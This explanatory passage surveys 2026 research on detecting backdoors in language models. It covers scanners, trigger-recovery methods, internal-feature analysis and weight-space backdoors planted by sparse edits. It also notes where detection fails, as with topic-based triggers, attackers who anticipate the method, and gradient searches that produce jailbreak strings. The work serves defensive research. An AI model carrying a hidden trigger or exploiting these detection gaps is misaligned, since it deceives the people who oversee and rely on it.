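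Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends the scanner as one layer of defence among several and notes that it works best on backdoors that produce fixed responses. The scanner may find little trace of a backdoor tied to a topic. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorisation premise on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter or similar fiction, and only 1 of 512 freely generated texts related to the trigger. Microsoft has not tried the method on models that handle images. An image classifier outputs only labels, so it could not reproduce its poisoned examples in the same way.

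Hughes and colleagues tested other ways of recovering triggers on about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and none exposed every backdoor. They assumed the defender knows which behaviour to look for. Trying about 24,000 vocabulary entries one at a time, much as Kurita and colleagues had proposed for BERT, ranked the true trigger first in 14 of 28 settings. The researchers had added the trigger to the list, so this result measures how well the method ranks a trigger that is already among the candidates. Gradient-based searches never found the trigger and instead produced general-purpose strings that break a model's safety training.

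Some researchers look for the trigger inside the model. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch language after a trigger, and found that separate internal features detect the trigger and carry out the switch. Suppressing only the features that detect the trigger may therefore leave the behaviour intact. For 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, identified a word fragment from the trigger using the weights alone, without running the model. The two models tested had fewer than half a billion parameters, and the method failed in all 16 cases where the attacker anticipated it.

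Attackers can also edit a language model's weights directly, as Shen and colleagues did with vision transformers. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, planted backdoors through sparse weight edits and built a scanner that analyzes the changed weights and searches for triggers. Tanveer recommends the scanner for choosing which models to inspect more closely, not for certifying that a model is clean.
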